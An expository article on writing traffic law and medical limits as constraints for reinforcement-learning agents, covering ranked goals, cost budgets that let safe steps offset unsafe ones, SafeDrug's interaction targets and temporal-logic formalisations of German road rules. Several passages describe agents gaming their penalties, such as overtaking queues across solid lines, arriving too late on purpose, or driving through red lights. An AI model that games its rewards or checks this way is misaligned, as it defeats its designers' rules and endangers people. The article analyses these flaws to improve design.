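In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 method still combines its rules into a single reward. Their agent makes a separate prediction for each of five goals, ranked as safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. It removes the actions that are clearly worse for safety, then those clearly worse for risk, and so on down the list. Small differences count as ties, because otherwise the car might stand still for a negligible gain in clearance. They compared this agent with one trained on a weighted sum, at simulated junctions without traffic lights.

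| Traffic density | Success, weighted sum | Success, ranked goals | Collisions, weighted sum | Collisions, ranked goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 82% | 25% | 18% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 68% | 47% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 43% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

Ranking helped, especially in heavy traffic. But the agent that put safety first still collided in 18% to 35% of runs, which is far too often for a road. The test also did not include any exceptions to traffic rules.

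### Emergency access to a patient's record

Hospitals face a similar conflict between privacy and treatment. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency department, and the doctor needs to check for allergies before giving an antibiotic but does not have permission to open the patient's record. Many record systems have a "break the glass" function for this situation. The doctor logs in under their own name, confirms the emergency and usually gives a reason. The system then opens the record, often for a limited time.

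The log typically shows who opened the record, when, which parts they viewed and what reason they gave, so a privacy officer can review the access afterwards. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule requires healthcare providers to have a procedure for emergency access and to record activity in systems that hold patient data.

Breaking the glass gives an identified member of staff access to one patient's record, after which the ordinary permissions apply again. An unrestricted override, such as a shared administrator password, might open every patient's record without identifying the user or requiring a reason. In a rulebook, preserving life would rank above keeping the record closed, and the privacy score could be the number of parts of the record opened. Viewing the allergy list would then be better than viewing the whole psychiatric history, because it meets the medical need with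 a smaller violation.

A treatment system could follow the same procedure by requesting emergency access and having a named clinician confirm the emergency. Just as a yellow light prevents some conflicts on the road, hospitals can prevent some by asking patients before planned surgery what staff may see in an emergency.

### When exceptions become habits or excuses

An agent rewarded for progress has an incentive to use an exception as often as it can. If the software in the solid-line experiment mistook a queue of cars for an obstacle, the lower penalties could teach the agent to overtake queues across a solid line. Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the test for an exception outside the agent, as Bogdoll and colleagues did. The agent then cannot loosen the test, although the test can still make mistakes. Designers can also train the agent on queues where crossing still carries the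 full penalty.

An agent could also exploit dead ends. Once the car in the opening example is too close to stop, driving straight through might rank above stopping in the middle of the junction. If the agent receives no penalty for violations it can no longer avoid, it could learn to arrive too late on purpose. A rulebook that compares complete paths can prevent this, because braking from 55 metres away breaks no rule and therefore ranks first. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead and the agent receives the full penalty for crossing even when it could no longer stop.

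People can misuse rankings too. Chang and colleagues describe a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. They interpret this as putting passenger comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. If the ranking were published, a regulator could reject that priority, and the car could log which higher rule it relied on each time it broke a lower one.

Such a log needs careful reading, because the recorded reason can depend on technical definitions. When Chang and colleagues changed how their software sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right, the preferred path changed in 23 comparisons, but the rule that decided the preference changed in 251.

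The safest exceptions are those that lawmakers have already written down. A designer can include them in an instantaneous constraint, for example by setting the cost of crossing a solid line to 0 when an obstacle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear, and to 1 otherwise. The agent then has no conflict to resolve. But Halder and colleagues note that listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance is often impractical. A ranking is most useful for the conflicts that nobody listed, but regulators have also had the least chance to check what the car will do in those cases.

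## Where a limit on the total permits what the rule forbids

Ranked rules help when a car has no lawful action left. But a car with a positive cost budget may break a rule even when it could have obeyed. A budget of zero prevents this if costs are never negative, but most experiments use a larger one. How much a larger budget permits depends on whether it averages over steps, trips, time or patients.

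### Safe steps that offset unsafe ones

In the example from Wei and colleagues, costs alternate between −1 and +1 over 100 episodes. The safe episodes offset the unsafe ones, so the soft violation is 0 even though the hard violation is 50.

The same thing can happen on a road. Suppose the cost is the car's speed minus the speed limit, measured once a second. A car that drives at 45 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone for 100 seconds has a total cost of −500. If it then drives at 100 kilometres an hour for ten seconds, it adds 500, so its soft violation is zero but its hard violation is 500.

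Offsetting also weakens the penalty during training. In the alternating example, an ordinary Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero and changes by each episode's cost never rises above 1, because each safe episode cancels the increase from the unsafe one before it. The penalty weight in LSVI-AE never decreases, so it would reach at least 50 by the end.

Making all costs non-negative removes the credit for safe steps, but a budget can still permit a dangerous one. Xiong and colleagues point out that a very high cost at one step can fit within a small total if the other steps have low costs. Suppose a designer wants a sedated patient's blood pressure to fall by no more than 20 mmHg in any hour, and expresses this as a budget of 480 mmHg over 24 hours. If the pressure falls by 15 mmHg in each of 23 hours and by 60 in the other, the total is 405, which is within budget even though the fall in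 one hour was three times the intended limit.

### Lawful trips that offset unlawful ones

A limit of 0.1 red-light violations per trip allows an average of 100 violations in 1,000 trips. The car could run one red light on each of 100 trips, or ten on each of 10 trips. If running a red light saves time, the best policy will run as many as the limit allows.

The violations can also follow a pattern. Suppose one trip in ten passes a slow traffic light, and the car runs that light whenever it is red but stops at every other red light. The car averages at most 0.1 violations per trip, but it never stops for pedestrians at that junction.

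*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in a simulated double-pendulum balancing task. The simulation was deterministic, but the starting position varied. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned to prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Their average cost met the limit, but the cost of individual runs varied widely, and some runs resembled those of an agent trained with no limit.

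### Violations that come late

Because discounting gives late violations little weight, a budget of 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.99 allows about 15 violations around step 500. The weights of all steps from 688 onwards add up to just under 0.1. A car that makes ten decisions a second could therefore obey the speed limit for 69 seconds, then exceed it for the rest of the journey, however long, and stay within the budget.

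Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no fixed end, but it makes little sense for a traffic rule, since running a red light is just as illegal at the end of a trip as at the start. Designers can instead give each run a fixed length and leave costs undiscounted, as Sootla and colleagues did in all the experiments with their own method.

### Drug interactions as a target rate

In an example from medicine, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) trained a program called SafeDrug to recommend a combination of drugs for each hospital visit, based on the patient's diagnoses and procedures. They used records of 14,995 visits by 6,350 patients and a list of 448 pairs of drug types with reported harmful interactions. SafeDrug learns by imitating past prescriptions, not by reinforcement learning, but it handles interactions much as a program with a budget for them would.

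The interaction rate is the number of listed pairs in a recommendation divided by the number of all possible pairs. The designer sets a target rate γ. During training, the weight on matching the doctors' prescriptions is

β = 1 if the rate is at most γ

β = max(0, 1 − (rate − γ) / K) if the rate is above γ

where K controls how strongly the program reacts. The remaining weight, 1 − β, goes to avoiding interactions. With a target of 0.06 and K = 0.05, a rate of 0.08 gives β = 0.6. Once the rate falls to 0.06, β is 1 and the program has no further reason to avoid interactions. After training, it recommends every drug with a score above 0.5, with no check on pairs.

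At a target of 0.06, SafeDrug recommended about 20 drugs per visit. Twenty drugs form 190 pairs, so the target permits 11 listed interactions for a single patient.

The rate also falls when a patient takes more drugs that don't interact. Five drugs with one listed interaction have a rate of 1 in 10 pairs, which is above the target. If the program adds five drugs that interact with nothing, the rate drops to 1 in 45, or 2.2%, but the patient still takes the harmful pair.

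A limit on the average across patients can allow even more interactions in one patient. If ten patients take 20 drugs each, an average rate of 6% means 114 listed interactions in total. Nine patients could have 5 each and the tenth could have 69. SafeDrug makes this less likely because its training rule compares each patient's rate with the target.

Recent drug recommenders still use target interaction rates. *GRAIN* (2026) sets a target of 0.05 and adjusts its weights using the rate measured across a validation set, so one patient's low rate can offset another's high one. *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization* (2026) also uses a measured rate, adjusting the weight on interactions after each pass through the training data. PyHealth, a software library for medical AI, still offers SafeDrug with a default target of 0.08, almost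 the same as the rate of 0.0808 in the doctors' own prescriptions.

An exception is *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026), which uses hard logical rules instead of a target. Its interaction rate was 77.5% lower than SafeDrug's, but not zero.

However, banning every listed pair could do harm. *HiRef* (2025) notes that the usual list comes from statistical associations between drugs and side effects, and that many of its pairs appear in real prescriptions. A doctor may have good reason to accept a mild or uncertain interaction and monitor the patient. A target rate is defensible for such pairs, but not for combinations that a patient must never receive. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test for medical AI systems, counts only interactions classed as major or contraindicated, but it divides their count by the number of drug pairs and averages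 the result over cases. A case with one contraindicated pair among 190 could therefore look safe, with a score of about 0.5%.

### Allowed steps that add up to too much

Conversely, a limit on each step can permit a total that the rule forbids. Suppose a painkiller's instructions allow 1 gram per dose, at least four hours between doses, and 4 grams a day. A system that checks only the size and timing of each dose could give six doses, or 6 grams, in 24 hours. Checking each dose of doxorubicin separately could likewise miss a breach of its lifetime limit, and checking each disclosure of data separately could miss that several together identify a patient. On the road, a system that checks only what a van is doing now can't tell that it has passed the 20-minute limit in a loading bay.

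An agent can enforce a total one step at a time if its state includes the remaining budget. In the method of Sootla and colleagues, the remaining budget z starts at the full amount and changes after each step to

z_next = (z − c) / γ

where c is the cost of the step and γ is now the discount factor. Without discounting, the agent simply subtracts each cost. After three 1-gram doses of the painkiller, 1 gram remains. After the fourth, nothing remains, so the largest permitted dose is zero until the next day. If the state left out the remaining budget, a patient who had already taken 4 grams could look the same to the agent as one who had taken none.

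Wachi and colleagues prove that a budget for each run is equivalent to a limit at every step, but the equivalence holds only if costs are never negative. With negative costs, a run can go over budget and come back under it later. For example, the speeding car could drive at 100 first and slow down afterwards.

When a step uses none of the budget, the formula still divides by the discount factor of 0.99, so the remaining budget grows slightly. A car that starts with a budget of 0.1 red lights and drives lawfully for 230 steps, or 23 seconds, has a budget of just over 1, which is enough to run a red light.

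Sootla and colleagues train the agent by replacing its usual feedback with a fixed penalty whenever the remaining budget is negative. They prove that, with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy whose expected loss is finite keeps every run within budget with probability one. In practice, the penalty must be finite, which approximates this result. In their tests, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but some runs went over budget again at penalties of 10,000 and 100,000, probably because of numerical problems.

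They trained each method five times and tested most of the resulting policies on 100 runs each. In a pendulum swing-up task, three standard algorithms with this modification never exceeded the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes did. In a harder navigation task, a few runs of the modified algorithm still went over budget. When they removed the remaining budget from the state in the double-pendulum task, the agent became too cautious and left part of its budget unused.

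The method can also train one policy for many budgets by starting each training run with a different amount. That could suit a clinic where some patients arrive with much of their lifetime dose already used. But the method does not prevent violations during training.

### How the constraints are related

Wachi and colleagues show which kinds of constraint can express others. Among constraints on expected values, a per-step average constraint can express any limit on the expected total if its threshold can vary from step to step. Among constraints that must hold with probability one, an instantaneous constraint with a varying threshold can express both a budget for each run and a fixed limit at every step. An algorithm for the more general constraint can therefore, in principle, handle the others.

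The result for expected values is harder to use because its threshold at each step is the expected remaining budget, which depends on the policy. A designer therefore cannot specify it before training. With a budget for each run, the agent can calculate what remains from the costs it has already incurred.

Neither result converts a positive budget on the expected total into a limit on every run, and no result could, because a policy can meet that budget and still break the rule on some runs.

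### Training for zero violations

Wagner and colleagues tested SB-TRPO, their algorithm for budgets of zero, against ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, in which simulated robots have to avoid hazards or stay below a speed limit. Every method had a cost limit of zero and was trained five times for 20 million steps. The researchers measured both the average cost and the share of episodes with no violation.

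The table shows six of the methods on a task where a simulated car must reach a goal among hazards. C-TRPO is a relative of CPO, and CUP is another method designed for limits on expected total cost.

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.1 | 8.5 | 89% |
| CPO | −0.89 | 13 | 82% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.29 | 16 | 75% |
| SB-TRPO | 2.1 | 18 | 66% |
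| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.6 | 54 | 45% |
| CUP | 6.1 | 110 | 15% |

The first four methods would all meet the benchmark's usual cost limit of 25, although 11% to 34% of their episodes included a violation. SB-TRPO earned the most reward of the four but was the least safe. It was safer on easier tasks, with no violation in 98% to 100% of episodes on the two speed-limit tasks and 99% on a task of driving in a circle.

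Wagner and colleagues also gave the other methods a cost limit of 15. On the easier tasks, these methods became much less safe and earned little extra reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety fell. Because no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, the researchers recommend adding safeguards, such as a shield, when the policy is in use.

*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) replaces the total cost with the worst violation at any single step. Safe steps cannot offset an unsafe one, because they do not lower the maximum. From each state, the agent estimates the worst violation that would still occur if it acted as safely as possible from then on. If the estimate is zero or below, the agent seeks reward among the actions it considers safe. Otherwise, it tries to reduce the worst violation.

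The policy is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise. It can learn separate options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. A simpler policy might average the two and hit the obstacle.

They compared the method with four others on two tasks in which a simulated robot must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of steps above the limit per episode. CAL and ALGD trained with a budget of 25 such steps, while the other three methods aimed to obey the limit at every step. The figures are averages over five separately trained policies.

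| Method | Aim | Swimmer: reward | Swimmer: cost | HalfCheetah: reward | HalfCheetah: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAL | Average budget | 31 | 27.9 | 2,631 | 28.3 |
| ALGD | Average budget | 49 | 6.5 | 2,695 | 42.0 |
| RESPO | Every step | 37 | 8.4 | 2,323 | 8.4 |
| RAC | Every step | 75 | 14.5 | 5,014 | 391.7 |
| Safe Score Matching | Every step | 45 | 0.5 | 2,754 | 0.0 |

Safe Score Matching had by far the lowest cost on both tasks and, on HalfCheetah, the highest reward of the methods within the budget. But RAC's results show that aiming for safety at every step doesn't guarantee it. On HalfCheetah, two of its five policies broke the limit at almost every step. On Swimmer, its average cost was below 25, but costs varied so much between policies that at least one must have been above 25. This variation matters because a deployed system uses one trained policy, not the average of five.

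Li and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated quadcopters and an F-16. They measured how often each method judged a starting state safe when its own policy then broke a limit from that state. CAL, which limits only expected cost, made this mistake most often on every task. Safe Score Matching made it less often, but its safety estimate is learned and can be wrong. Its theory also assumes that each action has only one possible result.

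*Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in simulated traffic. The method combined a limit on expected total cost with a check on the next five steps. A neural network predicted whether those steps would remain safe, using rules about speed, direction and time to collision. Each constraint had its own Lagrange multiplier.

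The researchers trained the car on 20 randomly generated maps in the MetaDrive simulator and tested it on 20 new ones, with other traffic and frequent accident scenes. Each collision or lane departure added 1 to the total.

| Method | Trips that reached the destination | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety limit | 71% | 15.25 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
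| Long- and short-term constraints | 91% | 1.31 |

Adding the short-term check improved both safety and progress. But the check only changed a penalty during training, so nothing stopped the car from taking an action that failed the check. The car also averaged 1.31 collisions or lane departures per trip, which is far too many for a real road. In separate tests at roundabouts and intersections, another method had a lower cost but completed fewer trips.

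### What stricter limits cost

Wachi and colleagues note that constraints which must hold with probability one usually reduce reward. Tightening a limit cannot raise the highest achievable reward, because the looser limit permits every policy that the stricter one does. Training rarely finds the best policy, however, so a stricter method can still earn more reward, as the MetaDrive experiment shows.

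The loss from always obeying the rule is sometimes small. If running a red light saves one minute, a car allowed to run an average of 0.1 red lights per trip finishes only six seconds sooner, on average, than a car that always stops.

It can be much larger in treatment. Yang and colleagues trained SafeDrug with a range of target interaction rates and measured the overlap between its recommendations and the doctors' prescriptions. They divided the number of drugs on both lists by the number on at least one.

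| Target rate | Measured rate | Drugs per visit | Overlap with prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 13.8 | 0.42 |
| 0.02 | 2.5% | 17.6 | 0.47 |
| 0.04 | 3.8% | 18.9 | 0.51 |
| 0.06 | 5.9% | 19.9 | 0.52 |
| 0.08 | 7.2% | 20.8 | 0.53 |

Reducing the target from 0.08 to 0.04 did little harm, but reducing it to zero removed about seven drugs per visit and a fifth of the overlap. Some interactions remained even then. With about 14 drugs per visit, a rate of 0.7% means roughly two listed interactions in every three visits.

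The drop in overlap with doctors' prescriptions probably overstates the medical harm. About 8% of the drug pairs doctors prescribed were on the interaction list, so a program that avoids those pairs scores worse even when it finds a safer drug that works equally well. But some of the drugs it leaves out may have been necessary, and past prescriptions cannot show how the patients would have fared without them.

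## Writing traffic law as a cost

To apply a limit at every step, a designer needs a function that takes the current state and action and returns a number. Legislators wrote traffic law for people, however, and left the details to the courts. A designer can write a few rules as a cost in one line, but others depend on what the car did earlier or on what another driver is about to do.

### A speed limit, a stop sign and right of way

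A speed limit is the easiest of the three. The cost is the car's speed, and the threshold is the limit at the car's position. But the number on the sign is only part of that threshold. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, define the maximum speed on a German motorway as the lowest of four speeds:

- the lowest posted limit of any lane the car occupies
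- the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see
- the maximum for its type of vehicle, such as 80 kilometres an hour for a lorry
- the highest speed from which it can slow down gently for a lower limit ahead

Suppose a car on a wet motorway has 100 metres of visibility, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It can stop within the distance it can see only at speeds up to 105 kilometres an hour, so that is its threshold even where the sign allows 130. The threshold also falls before a sign with a lower limit. If the limit drops from 130 to 100 and gentle braking means at most 2 metres per second squared, the car has to start slowing about 133 metres before the sign. The state must therefore include the visibility, the current limit and the next limit.

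The cost at a stop sign depends on whether the car stopped before crossing the line. A car crossing at 2 metres per second may have just set off after a proper stop, or it may be rolling through. If the state contains only position and speed, it is the same in both cases, so no function of state and action can assign a cost of 0 to the first and 1 to the second. The designer has to add memory to the state, such as a timer that measures how long the car has stood still at the line. Crossing then costs 1 if the timer shows too short a stop, and 0 otherwise.

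Temporal logic can express such a rule exactly. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, write the German stop-sign rule in roughly this form:

G( crosses line ∧ stop sign ∧ ¬traffic light → O( G[0, 3 s]( line ahead ∧ standing still ) ) )

Here G means "always", ∧ "and", ¬ "not", → "if … then" and O "at some earlier moment". G[0, 3 s] means "for the next three seconds". Whenever the car crosses the line at a stop sign with no working traffic light, it must already have stood still in front of the line for three seconds. The formula uses metric temporal logic because the older linear temporal logic cannot directly express a duration.

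Software can translate a formula like this into an automaton, the same kind of machine that a shield uses to track a rule. The automaton's state serves as the memory, so the designer doesn't have to invent a timer for each rule. But O covers the whole recording so far, so a stop at one junction would also count as a stop at the next. The researchers avoid this by allowing only one junction in each scenario. A car on a long trip would have to reset its memory after each junction.

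Whether a car respects right of way depends on what happens after it enters the junction. Under the same set of rules, a car may enter only if it does not endanger a vehicle with priority. It endangers that vehicle if it occupies the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other vehicle arrives, enters that area within half a second of the other vehicle leaving, or makes the other vehicle brake noticeably.

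A car deciding whether to pull out has to predict where an approaching vehicle will go, while anyone checking a recording later can see where it went. Suppose the approaching vehicle has priority and signals that it will turn off, but 5% of vehicles that signal this way go straight on and would be endangered. If endangering a vehicle has a cost of 1, pulling out has an expected cost of 0.05. A threshold of 0.05 on expected cost would let the car pull out every time, so it would endanger someone about once in 20 attempts. If the designer applies the threshold to the worst possible outcome instead, the car has to wait for every vehicle that might go straight, whatever its indicator shows.

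### How much road law researchers have formalised

Rizaldi and Althoff (2015), in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, started with part of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty that many countries use as the basis for their traffic codes. They were interested in liability, and argued that if a manufacturer can prove its car always obeys the rules, nobody can hold the car responsible for a collision.

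Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, moved on to the German law on overtaking. They distinguish codifying a rule, which means putting its sentences into logic, from concretising it, which means defining each term by positions, speeds and accelerations. They consider concretising harder.

German law, for example, requires a driver who moves left to overtake not to endanger anyone following in that lane. The codified version requires the car to keep a safe distance from the vehicles behind whenever it begins to overtake. The researchers justified this reading of "endanger" with court decisions and legal commentaries, which let an overtaking driver make a follower slow down as long as the follower can do so safely. The law also requires the driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which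 the researchers read as the moment when the gap to the overtaken vehicle is large enough. Taken literally, their formula forbids returning even a fraction of a second later.

They used Isabelle, a program for checking mathematical proofs, to produce software that can test a recorded drive against these formulas. The software covers only part of the overtaking law, and only on motorways, and its model of a lane cannot represent a 90-degree turn. Three years later, *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) still found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature.

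The 2020 motorway paper by Maierhofer and colleagues covers nine rules, including those on safe distance, passing on the right, and leaving a lane free for emergency vehicles. The researchers restated each rule in plain language so that lawyers could check it, then tested eight of the rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 78% of vehicles obeyed the speed rule, 63% kept a safe distance, and 37% obeyed all eight rules. An agent trained to imitate these drivers would learn to break the law, while one that obeyed the rules would often drive differently from the traffic around it. The researchers argue that automated cars can still fit in because they react faster.

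The 2022 junction paper adds five rules, on stop signs, traffic lights, giving way to the right, priority signs and left turns. It leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, trams, police officers' signals and blocked views, which cause much of the difficulty at a city junction. About 90% of the recorded vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, and those that broke it typically rolled through slowly or stopped just past the line. However, most of the recorded vehicles never passed a stop sign and so satisfied the rule automatically. Compliance rates for a learned driver should therefore count only the occasions when a rule applied.

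Maierhofer and colleagues also point out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's mathematical safety model, has no basis in any national law. A shield built on it may prevent collisions that the car would cause, but the car could still break traffic law.

Some newer projects use language models for the translation. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) lists several, including TR2MTL, which turns traffic rules into metric temporal logic. This could speed up codifying the rules, but someone still has to decide what "endanger" means in metres and seconds.

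### Vague terms and the numbers that replace them

Traffic law is often vague on purpose. According to the motorway paper, legislators avoid precise definitions that nobody could check afterwards, because courts have to be able to judge cases with little evidence. *On the problem of making autonomous vehicles conform to traffic law* (Prakken, 2017) examines Dutch traffic law for features that make law hard to formalise, including exceptions, conflicts between rules, vagueness and open texture, which means that nobody can settle in advance how a term applies to every new case. Words like "reasonable" give judges the flexibility they need but are too imprecise for a cost function.

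The two papers on German law replace such terms with numbers that the researchers chose:

| Legal idea | Number used |
|---|---|
| Stopping at a stop sign | Standing still for 3 seconds within 1 metre of the line |
| Being able to stop for a yellow light | Braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| Braking abruptly on an empty road | Braking harder than 2 metres per second squared |
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
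| Passing on the right only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Obstructing the flow of traffic | Driving at least 54 km/h below the permitted speed |

Each number sets a sharp boundary that isn't in the law. Under these settings, passing a slow queue on the right is lawful at 19 kilometres an hour above the queue's speed but a violation at 21. Even "standing still" has no single value. The motorway paper sets it at 0.01 metres per second or less, and the junction paper, from the same research group, sets it at 0.1.

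Some settings greatly change what a rule requires. The motorway paper assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of about 10 metres per second squared. For two cars travelling at 108 kilometres an hour, its formula then gives a safe gap of only 11 metres. An agent could always keep this gap and still appear to a police officer to be tailgating. With a reaction time of 1 second, the gap would be 32 metres.

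Setting numerical limits so strict that no court could object works for a stop sign, where a longer stop only delays the car, but it fails when two rules conflict. A car that drives very slowly obeys the speed rule but may break the rule against obstructing traffic, and a car that brakes early and hard to protect its following distance may break the rule against braking without cause.

### Costs of 0 or 1, and graded costs

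Once the terms are defined, the simplest cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. This is easy to interpret but gives the agent little to learn from. A car that crosses a stop line at 10 metres per second gets the same cost as one that crosses at 0.5, although the second nearly stopped. Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, make a similar point about rewards for completing a task, which an agent in a complex environment receives too rarely to learn from.

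Signal temporal logic instead grades how well a run obeys a rule. The grade, called robustness, is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. For "speed at most 50", the robustness at any moment is 50 minus the speed. For "speed always at most 50", it is the lowest of those values over the run. A car that drives at 45, 48, 52 and 47 kilometres an hour has values of 5, 2, −2 and 3, so its robustness is −2. If the values were added instead, the three lawful moments would offset the unlawful one.

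The robustness of "rule A and rule B" is the lower of the two rules' values. These values may be in different units, such as a margin of 3 kilometres an hour for one rule and 2 metres for the other. The choice of units does not affect whether a run is lawful, because that depends only on the sign. But it can change which rule has the lower number, and the agent gets feedback only about that rule as it learns.

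Manganaris and colleagues use robustness to train robots on tasks with several stages, where the safety rules can change between stages. Their agent learns to predict whether its lowest future robustness will be positive, and chooses only among actions for which it predicts that it will be. Nobody has to choose a cost budget by hand, because the limit is zero for every task. However, the formal constraint applies to the expected value of the lowest robustness in a run, so nine runs with a lowest value of 5 could offset a tenth with −2. The researchers tested the method in simulation and on a robotic arm, but not on a car.

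Like any fixed penalty, a graded cost subtracted from the reward fails to deter the agent when breaking the law gains it more than the penalty takes away. Suppose the agent loses 0.1 points a second for each kilometre an hour over the limit. If driving 10 over gains it 1.2 points a second, it will speed, because the penalty is only 1 point a second. A designer can avoid this by using the graded value to guide learning and a threshold of zero at every step to decide which actions the car may take.

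For a long time, researchers rarely wrote traffic law as a cost. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found no paper that strictly enforced speed limits. The papers that dealt with speeding based the penalty on how far the car exceeded the limit. Most reviewed papers added up their reward terms for safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, which gives no term priority. Others weighted the terms, often by hand, although the right weights may differ between a motorway and a city street. None of the papers adjusted the reward to the driving context.

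### Misread signs and local differences

A car computes its cost from sensor readings, which may be wrong. Suppose the software mistakes one red light in 10,000 for green, and each car meets ten red lights a day. A fleet of 1,000 cars would then run about one red light a day and record a cost of zero each time. No constraint, however strict, can prevent violations that the cost function misses, and the company would need evidence from outside the car's log to discover them.

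A safety margin can allow for errors in a measured quantity such as speed. If the speedometer may be wrong by 1 kilometre an hour, the designer can set the threshold at 49 in a 50 zone. The colour of a traffic light allows no such margin. The car could treat every doubtful light as red, but braking suddenly at a green light can cause a rear-end collision. The research on German law mostly avoids this problem because its junction rules assume an unobstructed view, and its tests used recordings and simulations in which the position of every vehicle was already known.

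Traffic law also differs between countries. After stopping at a red light, a driver in Germany may turn right only where a green-arrow sign permits it, while a driver in most of the United States may turn right unless a sign forbids it. Some German motorways have no speed limit. If the designer has built the local rules into the reward, the agent may need retraining for each country. If the rule is a separate function that the car checks before acting, the designer can replace the function and keep the policy, though a policy that was not trained under the new rule may drive badly.

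### Traffic rules in two driving agents from 2026

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combine temporal logic with PPO-Lagrangian. An automaton monitors each rule and issues a cost when the car breaks it. The designer weights this cost by the rule's importance, and each rule has its own Lagrange multiplier. The agent also receives the automaton's state, so it can take past events into account.

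PPO-LTL was trained three times in the CARLA driving simulator, with a strict cost limit of 0.02 and a looser one of 0.1. The table compares it with plain PPO and two other methods.

| Method | Collision rate | Number of collisions | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 | 8 | 1.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 | 103 | 7.7% |
| PPO with a shield | 0.267 | 164 | 7.2% |
| PPO-LTL, strict limit | 0.143 | 154 | 7.7% |
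| PPO-LTL, looser limit | 0.170 | 10 | 23.6% |

The looser version made clearly more progress than plain PPO, although it still completed less than a quarter of its route. The strict version had the lowest collision rate but about 19 times as many collisions as plain PPO, and the paper does not explain this discrepancy. Collision rates also varied so much between training runs that the strict version's lower rate could be due to chance. Its average cost was 0.25, far above its limit.

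It is also unclear how much the temporal logic contributed. A variant that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed 26.9% of the route on average, although its results varied widely between runs.

Two features of the method matter more for traffic law than these scores. First, the limit applies to the expected cost, so a formula that begins with "always" turns into a budget that permits occasional violations. Second, a formula can look right and mean something else. The paper's example for traffic lights is

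G( intersection → F green )

where F means "eventually". A car that enters on red satisfies this formula as soon as the light later turns green. To forbid the act itself, the formula would have to be G( enters intersection → ¬red ). Logic makes a rule precise, but someone still has to check that it is the right rule.

*An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a driving system that follows a passenger's requests to go fast, drive comfortably or stop. A language model interprets the request, and a reinforcement learning agent changes the car's speed by up to 3 metres per second at each one-second step. Traffic rules are part of the reward. The agent loses 10 points for running a red light, failing to yield at a pedestrian crossing, speeding or stopping without reason. It gains 2 points for a correct stop and loses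 50 for a collision. The researchers chose these values by trial and error.

The first design penalised the agent if it failed to brake within a set distance of a red light. The agent stopped too early when that distance was long, and learned to avoid the penalty and drive through when it was short. The second design replaced the distance with an imaginary car that appears at the stop line whenever the light is yellow or red, or a pedestrian is crossing. The agent approaches the line as it would a stationary vehicle, and the penalty grows steadily as the time to collision falls below two seconds. With this graded penalty in place of a yes-or-no rule, the agent learned to stop much more reliably.

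The rule is still only one term in the total reward. In fast mode, driving at the speed limit earns 3 points a second from the speed term alone, so the 10-point penalty for running a red light equals the reward for just over three seconds of driving. The imaginary car and the points for stopping make waiting more attractive, but nothing in the system prevents the car from running the light.

The car had no collisions in 25 simulated test runs for each driving style. With so few runs, the true collision rate could be as high as 11%. Braoui and colleagues say the agents respect traffic rules, but their result tables list speeds, gaps and collisions, not how often the agents ran red lights or broke speed limits.

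### Learning to recognise a broken rule

Some traffic rules depend on conditions that are easy to see but hard to define, such as whether roadworks have moved the lanes or whether an ambulance needs the car to make way. LSRE, the classifier from Cheng and colleagues, is meant for such rules. They compared it with the large vision-language model that labelled its training examples, using simulated scenes with emergency vehicles, roadworks and school buses.

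| Measure | LSRE | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Frames judged correctly | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe frames detected | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Frames judged correctly in new settings, after 10 training clips | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Typical time per decision | 9.4 ms | 2,917 ms |

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 40 metres while waiting for the large model's answer, though that time includes sending images over the internet. LSRE also predicts how the scene will develop, and on average it warned 2.5 seconds before the point the researchers had marked as the start of the danger.

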